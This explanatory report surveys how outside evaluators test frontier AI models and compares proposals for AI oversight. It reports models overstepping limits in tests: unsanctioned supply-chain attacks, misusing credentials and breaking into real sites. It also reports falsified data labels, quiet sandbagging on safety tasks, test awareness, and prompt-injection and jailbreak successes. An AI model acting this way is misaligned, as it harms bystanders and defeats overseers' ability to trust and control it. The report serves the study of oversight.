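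Publishing the tests is riskier, since developers can train their models to do well on them. Overseers can keep some questions secret, but this doesn't always help. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of users. Keeping part of each benchmark private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but moved them further apart on a few. The simulation is meant as a source of hypotheses, not as a forecast. It suggests that overseers who copy a good test need to keep checking whether it still measures something useful.

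Models with public weights are probably the best ones for overseers to practise on, because outsiders can run them, inspect their internal workings and retrain them. They are also nearly as capable as the best models. UK AISI found that on cybersecurity tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

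Overseers can learn general skills on open-weight models, but they also need time with each new frontier model before they can trust their own results. A tester who knows DeepSeek's models well may still not know how to get the best performance from OpenAI's. Knowledge of a model's behaviour may transfer even less well than knowledge of its abilities, since Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, made by the same company, responded very differently to the same line of text.

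### Using AI to check AI

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Taylor notes that when an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results in the summer of 2026, it also supplied proofs that others could check independently. He wants public, standardised tests of AI systems to include formal checks of this kind. Taylor runs an AI company, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea, but his example counts against Rost's argument because it shows that people can sometimes verify the work of a system that is better at the task than they are.

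Most questions about safety can't be settled by a proof. No proof can yet establish, for example, that an agent will never break into somebody's server. An overseer therefore has to look at what agents do, and AI can help mainly by reading far more records than people could.

Suppose an overseer has records of 100,000 tasks, and agents attempted a break-in during 100 of them. An AI grader flags 90 of those records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, or 999. The overseer's staff then have to read 1,089 records to find 90 of the 100 attempts.

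The ten that the grader missed are harder to deal with, because staff would have to read nearly 10,000 unflagged records, on average, to find one. They can check the grader with less work by planting records of known break-ins and counting how many it misses. This works only if the planted records resemble real ones, and inventing convincing examples takes a skilled person. AISI has published a statistical method for judging how reliable AI graders are, which addresses part of the problem.

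The strongest grader available may also come from the company under review. It could share the tested model's blind spots, and the overseer would depend on the developer for a tool as well as for the facts. Using a rival company's model reduces both problems. An open-weight model removes the dependence on the developer for a tool, though it would probably be a few months behind. Any of these graders may be weaker than a model that a developer has kept for its own use, so the overseer's tools may be weakest when it examines the most advanced systems. For those systems, the overseer may need the developer to provide a copy of its best model to use as a grader, and should compare the results with those of an independent grader.

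### Whether AI has a service record

As Downer argues, aviation regulators can rely on the record of earlier aircraft because designs change slowly. AI models could build up a record much faster than aircraft. If a company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day, they would need 23 days to match the 232 million flights that Boeing 737s made during Concorde's service. At that rate, a fault that occurred once in 10 million tasks would appear about 180 times in six months.

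But AI designs change too quickly for the record to build up in the same way. Four days before the post about Fable 5.2, peralice wrote about an ability that models then lacked, and the new model appeared to have it. Months of good behaviour by one version are some evidence about the next, but an overseer can't assume it will behave the same way.

The record also belongs to the developer. Dave and colleagues note that regulators can't see AI companies' capabilities directly and have to act on public signals, incident reports and press coverage. They say aviation and clinical trials have stabilised their information through mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting. A similar system for AI would let an overseer learn from millions of real tasks, but it would reveal only harms that somebody had noticed and would be least informative about a disaster that a model could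 cause only once.

An overseer could also make more use of old records if it knew how much a model had changed. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices specify in advance which changes they may make without a new review. Rost thinks developers of frontier AI could do something similar, with an outside regulator checking any change that went beyond the agreed limits. He warns that a system able to adapt to its tests might also get around those limits. The limits would also be hard to set, because nobody can yet predict exactly how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. A developer could at least run the same tests on the old and new versions and give the overseer the results, so the overseer could see where the old record was no longer a good guide.

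## What outside evaluators of AI have found

Outside evaluators have found security holes that AI developers missed, and in one case they reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the developer about how its model behaves. They have also run tests too short to reveal much and mistakenly given models access to the open internet.

### Security holes in products and safeguards

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites and act on a user's behalf. CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, had early access to learn how the product worked and then attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that a skilled attacker could have used to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team combined them with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions, and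 got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. In September OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report.

CAISI's team relied largely on ordinary computer security, a field where governments can hire people who have never worked for an AI developer. OpenAI's engineers knew far more about ChatGPT Agent than CAISI did, but they had released it with the vulnerabilities CAISI found.

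Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain's AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. AISI publishes few details because they could help attackers, so it is hard to tell how serious most of the vulnerabilities were. OpenAI has described one group, which AISI found in 2025 while testing the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, the safety monitors' reasoning, and model versions without the usual refusals. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and retraining its filters.

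### Whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety report published with the model in September, concludes that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding software. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

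AISI also tested Astra before its release, basing the test on recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source software projects during cybersecurity evaluations. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking task on which earlier attempts had failed, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra did, so it couldn't harm anyone. OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters, and AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning.

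In some runs Astra wrote malicious code for a project outside the task and invented people to submit it. OpenAI reported such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs. Later that month, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) gives the rate of completed attacks as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol.

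These rates depend heavily on the scenarios and the instructions. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI told it more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, it completed one in 4 of 49 runs.

OpenAI and AISI therefore ranked the two models in opposite orders. Both could be right, because a model can learn to ignore one kind of bait and still take another. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that they were, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. AISI was running further experiments to find out whether it had.

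Even so, AISI's result is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's general claim, and OpenAI deserves credit for including it in the same report. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests did not show that Astra was reliable elsewhere. OpenAI did not attribute the change to AISI.

### AISI's hardest simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack. In earlier ranges from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the designers planted a weak route for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

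Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI spent four days, 10 to 13 November 2026, running an early version on Zero Energy without OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. The results for three OpenAI models appear in Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
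| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence, because a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all twelve. Sol's failure is less conclusive, since AISI thought Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

OpenAI had already given both Astra models its top rating for cybersecurity risk, "Critical". A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results, which mainly concern the second condition, supported the rating.

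Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI misconfigured the test and gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they were effectively attackers who already had a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that they can move through a protected network than that they can break into one from outside, which a full attack would normally include. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no security staff watching it.

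AISI itself disclosed the error and these limits. It also called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than the range required.

Another outside test of GPT-6 Astra, by the security company Irregular, gave a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, who gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, saw it break into a hardened browser and an operating system. Irregular tested without public internet access, which may partly explain its lower result.

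OpenAI's experts made a setup error too. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They ran Astra against the public version, and it broke in after another 12 hours.

OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. OpenAI had rated the model Critical two weeks before AISI published its report, so the report confirmed OpenAI's judgement after the company had made the main decisions.

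### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could run them on its own servers without the company's help.

CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common technique for bypassing refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

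The evaluation shows what outsiders can measure without a developer's cooperation. But CAISI ran the weights directly, so it did not test any filters in DeepSeek's own service. The US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used the results to argue that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A department that promotes American AI had an obvious interest in publishing the measurements, though that doesn't make them wrong. DeepSeek had not asked for the evaluation and had no duty to change anything in response.

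### Checking a developer's figures and reasoning

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, wrote a set of virology questions that OpenAI also uses. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 per cent with refusals marked wrong and 63.1 per cent with refusals marked right. SecureBio leaves refusals out, which would make OpenAI's figure about 60 per cent. SecureBio's own result was 57.8 per cent, which broadly confirmed OpenAI's measurement.

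The results for safeguards were further apart. OpenAI judged at least 97 per cent of Astra's responses to risky biology requests to be safe. SecureBio found that a version with safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it thought the model should refuse. The two used different requests, and an answer can be safe without being a refusal. They also applied different standards, because OpenAI measured Astra against its own policy and SecureBio used its own view of what the policy should be.

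Outsiders can also review a developer's argument without repeating its tests. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the work of organisations using it. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed some of the reasoning and evidence. Such a review can catch a bad inference, but METR, like NASA's pre-launch reviewers, worked largely from evidence supplied by the organisation under review.

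In October 2026, METR reported that outside researchers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### Tests that were too short or missed something

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could run large numbers of tests and see the model's reasoning on only two of those days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, however, about half of Astra's samples mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, given the short testing time and the model's high awareness of testing.

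An earlier complaint about time came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting less than a week for safety checks on OpenAI's o3 model. Testers of GPT-4 had six months.

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no cases. In November 2026, OpenAI discovered that the model had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). AISI's test had missed this behavior, and OpenAI had not found it before release either.

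OpenAI's advantage was clearer in the search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with things it should refuse. Four private firms tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with hacking, and added defences against them. Its testers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, while the firms could see only which safeguards had blocked a request. One part of OpenAI's testing used about 200,000 hours of computing on a powerful chip. The firms may also have tested Astra after OpenAI had fixed the easiest problems. In a separate set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking.

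A test can also understate what a developer's next version will do. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's ranges in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference alone could easily be luck, because the newer version would do at least this much better about 18 per cent of the time if the two were equally good. But the newer version also completed a second range, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

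### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, two evaluators let models act outside their tests. On 25 July, AISI began a test on simulated networks and left internet access on so that the models could download tools. It had specified which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. AISI later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them and another company's models for the rest. For example, Sol used an access key that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services.

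AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

Irregular made a more basic mistake. It told the models they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test and they could get online. A fictional target's name happened to match a real website's address, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular paused the tests and began fixing the problem.

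These errors count seriously against the evaluators, because an overseer that harms bystanders will lose public trust and probably access too. But they aren't good evidence that developers should do the testing alone, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test that same month and done more damage. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope, internet access and monitoring of outside tests. AISI kept internet access off for Zero Energy but then made a different configuration error.

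### Which findings become public

The published record can't show how often outsiders find something important. Suppose evaluators run 20 tests and five of them, or one in four, reveal a serious problem. If the evaluators publish those five and only three of the others, the published success rate will be five in eight. If developers also block publication of three of the five serious findings, the rate will be two in five.

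Developers can influence what the public sees because they choose most of the testers, decide how long the tests last and can withdraw access later. They also write the summaries of outside tests that appear in their own safety reports. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text, because METR had received confidential information. Readers have no way to check whether OpenAI removed anything. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about how it had trained the model.

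Evaluators have their own reasons to report selectively. A model that breaks into every simulated network attracts more attention than one that does nothing unusual, and a firm that hopes for another contract may not want to embarrass its client.

Outside evaluators depend less on the developer when a model's weights are public. The AI Security Institute, for example, could run GLM-5.2 on 70 of its cybersecurity tasks and publish the result without the developer's approval. But the strongest models are closed, and outsiders have much less freedom to publish about them.

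Selection bias distorts how often outside evaluators appear to succeed more than it distorts the evidence that they can succeed. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities that outsiders found in ChatGPT Agent because they were real, regardless of how many other tests found nothing.

### What the successes had in common

Outside evaluators have had their clearest successes with results that someone could check without relying on the developer's interpretation, such as whether CAISI took over the agent's session or whether a model got through Zero Energy. They have had more trouble determining how a model tends to behave. On such questions, AISI and OpenAI got conflicting results, and Apollo could reach no firm conclusion.

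In the successful tests of its models, OpenAI gave the evaluators access that ordinary customers don't get, such as early versions, models with the filters off, or the model's raw reasoning. Without that access, AISI might have measured OpenAI's filters instead of the model's ability. The four private firms had less access than OpenAI's own testers and found less.

The evaluators also brought skills that did not come from building AI models. CAISI's and AISI's testers knew how attackers break into computers, and SecureBio knew virology. To find the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, they still needed experience running AI agents, but they did not need to know how to train a frontier model.

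Preparation partly made up for AISI's short access to GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had the model for four days, but it had spent five months building the network. At the median cost, the 12 runs would come to about $2,000, so most of the effort went into designing the test. An evaluator that starts designing its test only when a new model arrives will probably learn much less in the same four days.

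## Proposals for giving AI overseers the expertise they need

AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release only because OpenAI agreed. Several proposals would make such tests routine or compulsory, but they differ on who should run the tests and where the testers' knowledge would come from.

A hypothetical case helps to compare these proposals. A developer gives an overseer a new model 30 days before its planned release. On day 12, the testers find that in 6 of 200 runs the model used a password it had no permission to use. The developer replies that the model had detected that it was in a test and that its actions could harm nobody. Someone then has 18 days before the planned release to decide whether to believe this explanation.

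### Public evaluators

The most direct proposal is for governments to employ the testers. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where an accident could be severe, safety claims were expensive to check, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did most of the work on radio devices and company accounts, where there is far more to check and mistakes do less harm.

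From these cases they derived a procedure for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. The audited company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skill and access, or could build them most efficiently. A large number of audits that involve little sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Choose the kind of auditor whose independence and resources match the answers.

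One proposal for frontier AI is that public bodies should take a direct part in testing for the most serious risks, especially where testers need to see a model's internal workings. Private firms, under public supervision, could check how a company is run, most of its security and its scores on standard benchmarks.

The best argument for this division is that public bodies learn by testing. Stein and colleagues report that in aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, officials learned enough from continued access to companies to write more standardised guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. A government that leaves AI testing to others from the start may never learn enough to write good standards.

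The main objection is that governments would struggle to hire enough people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States may need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen auditors working on a single threat. A review covering four threats could occupy 48 people. AISI has about 100 technical staff, so reviewing two models at a time would leave almost no one for other work.

They call their estimate a rough first approximation. They scale the staffing of other regulators to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. If the industry's revenue doubled, this method would double the staffing estimate, even if developers released no more models than before.

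The study also recorded who does the auditing in each industry, but it didn't measure whether the auditing works. It presents aviation as one model for AI because the FAA is formally in charge there. But putting a public body in charge by law doesn't by itself give that body expertise. In practice, the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own employees to certify the 737 MAX.

### Private auditors with deep access

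In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an industry of private auditors, both companies and nonprofits, so that oversight doesn't rely entirely on governments having the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. These auditors would get much deeper access than outside evaluators usually have now. They would see inside models, study how the developer trained them and how it allocates computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff.

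They would also examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, which is an advantage over testing models one release at a time. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal, so a review tied to product releases might never have covered it.

The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon but say the top two are not yet feasible, so for now private auditors would still have to trust much of what companies tell them.

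Some of the suggested safeguards for trade secrets could limit what auditors learn. Letting a few auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises, as one suggestion has it, would restrict auditors little. Another suggestion, having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share, could hide details they need.

Private firms can pay more than governments, which is their biggest advantage in acquiring expertise. Their biggest weakness is that the developers they audit would normally pay them. To address this conflict of interest, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction, and a search for other ways to pay auditors. Several of these authors work for organisations that already assess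 AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well and could gain from more of it.

The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but it would work only if its staff could tell a careful audit from a careless one.

### Licensed private regulators and mandatory insurance

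Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that private firms regulate AI developers as well as audit them. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one. The regulators could set requirements, monitor developers and collect fines, and would compete on cost and efficiency.

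Hadfield and Clark think that overseeing AI will require new technology, such as machine-learning tools that search a company's data for signs of danger, and that the public sector is unlikely to build it. They argue that a firm that could sell such tools to every developer would have a reason to pay for the research. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.

One of their examples is the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a deadline for developers to hire a licensed firm to attack their models' safeguards. A group of experts would decide which firms' methods were good enough to justify high confidence in a model. As the group learned more, it would turn its general standard into detailed requirements or measurements.

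The plan works best when officials can measure the outcome directly. They can count self-driving car accidents and revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers crash too often. This doesn't work for rare disasters, because even a careless regulator would probably have a clean record for years. Officials would have to judge each regulator's methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the plan was meant to find in the private sector. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need technical expertise to evaluate the regulators.

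AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Hadfield and Clark answer that licensing sets the quality of the service, so these organisations can compete only on price and efficiency. But if the government can't tell good testing from bad, they can also win customers by being lenient, which makes the conflict of interest worse.

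The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire good testers and question a developer's excuses. It could also charge careful developers less, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for well-run plants.

An insurer has reason to acquire expertise only up to the amount it might have to pay. If a policy covers only the first $1 billion of a $50 billion disaster, the insurer, like an operator that bears only part of the damage, may skip a test even if the benefit to the public would easily justify the cost. Brundage and colleagues also mention that insurers have asked governments to rule on excluding AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some would rather not cover these risks. Insurance is more promising for common, moderate harms, where insurers can learn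 from claims.

### An industry-funded standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the US brokerage industry funds and the SEC supervises. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Within three days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal of this kind.

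Such a body could probably match industry salaries, as INPO does, because companies would cover the cost. Its staff would also see models from every member. In the invented case, they might know that models from three other developers had misused passwords in similar tests, and whether those developers had given the same excuse.

The Council on Foreign Relations article came out on 23 July. Its three authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and they think a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer. But they raise several problems that bear on what it would know:

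- **Access.** Developers now decide, one release at a time, what outsiders may see. A body without guaranteed access could evaluate only what they allowed.
- **Talent.** Most people who can test frontier models well work in the private sector.
- **Measurement.** Models outgrow benchmarks, and a certificate soon goes out of date when a developer keeps changing the system.
- **Secrecy.** A body that held unreleased models from every company would attract spies. If it became too cautious as a result, it might leave dangerous abilities unexamined.

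Another concern is that financial ties could compromise overseers' independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings lost the public's trust. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but the public members can also have conflicts of interest.

One proposal is to divide the work by who funds it. Only funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers would pay for shared testing equipment. This would keep the most important judgement away from the companies. But equipment also affects results, and if every tester used the same flawed tool, they would all miss the same fault.

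### Mandatory testing with a deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISSI to test the most capable models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined the blueprint provision by provision. The testing requirement would take effect only once CAISSI had enough skill and capacity. CAISSI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISSI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

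A legal duty would end the dependence on goodwill that made AISI lose 17 days of access in September. The federal government also has knowledge that no company can get by hiring, such as classified intelligence about cyberattacks and weapons. Khan points out that CAISSI could use it only with security clearances and arrangements between agencies that don't yet exist in usable form.

Khan's central criticism is that the test binds developers only as far as CAISSI has the capacity to carry it out, so the law provides less protection when the centre is busy. Suppose a full review takes 20 specialists 30 days, and the centre has 40 specialists. If three developers submit models in the same week, the centre has to give all three less attention or skip one, which can then go on sale on day 30.

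Khan suggests giving the centre a limited extension when it runs out of time. The prospect of a delay would also give developers a reason to lobby for more testers, whereas automatic release after a missed deadline lets them gain when Congress underfunds the centre. The extension would need a firm limit, because otherwise a hostile administration could hold up a company's product indefinitely.

According to Khan, a draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its current budget. Khan expects specialists' pay and classified computers to be harder to afford than ordinary computing, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one.

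The centre would also need methods that do not exist yet, such as an accepted way to measure how close a model is to escaping human control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. The blueprint would have CAISSI work these out with developers and others. Khan accepts that CAISSI needs their help but wants it to publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing may be quicker to set up than a system of certified private assessors, which the blueprint also calls for.

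Eight days after OpenAI made its proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This would give the overseer much more power, but the FAA already had the power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX and knew too little about MCAS to use it.

### Moving knowledge into government

Other schemes would bring industry's knowledge into whichever body does the testing. von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, reviews five of them:

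| Scheme | What officials could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secondments, in which staff move between industry and government for a time | Tacit knowledge, from working side by side | Staff may favour a future employer |
| Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision | How a new system behaves in practice | Participants may get special treatment, and the lessons may leave with them |
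| Advisory councils | Views from several fields | Industry can dominate the membership |
| Public consultations | Facts and practical objections | Well-funded companies write the most detailed replies |
| Research partnerships | Shared understanding over several years | The overseer may come to depend on its partners' money or equipment |

Secondments are the most useful way to narrow the skill gap because they pass on tacit knowledge, and they are also quick. Canada aims to bring 50 outsiders from technology, finance, science and other sectors into its public service. OpenAI's blueprint includes "tours of duty" for AI researchers, though Khan notes that it proposes no rules on conflicts of interest.

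Borrowed staff can leave an overseer more dependent than before if nobody learns from them. Von Knebel therefore recommends making knowledge transfer an explicit aim of each secondment. A researcher on loan might, for example, spend half of each week testing and the other half documenting that work and training permanent staff.

The same review recommends that regulators wait at least two years before taking a job with a company they have overseen. It cites evidence that commissioners who later join an industry become more favourable to it in their last year in office. But an AI researcher's knowledge would be out of date by the end of a two-year wait, so many researchers would refuse to work for an overseer. An overseer could recruit more of them by instead barring staff from cases that involve their past or likely future employers.

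Advisory councils cost less, but their members need to be chosen carefully. Only four of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI were ethicists, and the group dropped the idea of firm limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Two Peruvian regulators publish the comments they receive on draft rules and explain why they accepted or rejected each one. An AI overseer could do the same when developers criticise its tests, so that outsiders could see whose technical arguments prevailed.

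### One release under each proposal

In the 30-day review, the proposals give different people the job of answering the developer:

| Proposal | Who runs the tests | Whose tools and data | Who can say the developer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evaluator | Officials and appointed experts, perhaps with some of the developer's staff | Its own tests, with access to the model's internals | The evaluator, with whatever force the law gives it |
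| Private auditor | A firm that the developer normally pays | The firm's tests and the developer's records | The firm, in a report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators |
| Licensed regulator | A licensed firm that the developer chooses | The firm's own technology, with data it requires from the developer | The firm, which can impose requirements and fines |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, or experts it hires | Whatever the insurer demands before it will provide cover | The insurer, by raising the price or refusing cover |
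| Industry-funded body | The body's staff | Shared tools that developers pay for | The body, with little force until taking part is compulsory |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISSI | CAISSI's methods, developed with industry, and government intelligence | CAISSI, in findings that the developer must publish but can overrule |

All of them could check the developer's excuse by repeating the test with fewer clues that it is a test. The model misused the password in 3 per cent of the original runs. If the clues had made no difference, the chance of seeing no misuse in 200 new runs would be only about 0.2 per cent, so seeing none would support the developer's excuse. Disguising the test well would require a skilled designer but would probably take only a few days.

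The developer's records of how its own staff have used the model would be better evidence, because those tasks were real. A private auditor could read the records if its contract allowed it, and an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that didn't provide them. A public evaluator would need a law that let it demand them. An industry-funded body would have to request them, at least while participation was voluntary.

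If the developer delivers the records on day 29, the overseer may have no time to interpret them. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could then release the model anyway, so it could prevail by answering slowly. A rule that paused the countdown while the overseer waited for data would remove this advantage.

Even where private firms do the testing, every proposal except insurance needs some public experts to license those firms or check their work. Governments can combine the proposals, for example by testing the most dangerous abilities themselves and having private auditors inspect company records. This would need fewer officials than doing everything in-house, but they would have to be skilled enough to notice when an auditor had accepted a weak excuse.

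### Federal bills in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these ideas into law. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was the bill closest to the private-auditor model. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with support from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It drew on a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers.

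Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step forward but objected that it lacked truly independent verification and didn't require records to be made at the time of the events. Such records would matter a great deal in the password dispute, because a developer can't tailor them afterwards to fit its explanation.

*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chair of the House Energy Committee said in September that the bill would no longer advance. A revised outline that appeared in November would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, require outside evaluations of developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue, and allow orders to correct serious risks. The revenue threshold is ten times the one in California and New York.

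A separate bill, also by Obernolte, would give the government's testing centre a permanent legal basis and authorise money for it. The House Science Committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senators also had bills, including one for an AI "kill switch", but Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) found no timetable for a vote on them.

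Faisal blames rivalry between committees and disagreements over whether testing should be compulsory and whether federal rules should override state laws. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the incoming committee leaders favour stronger oversight. Their bills will still need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted broad federal regulation of AI.
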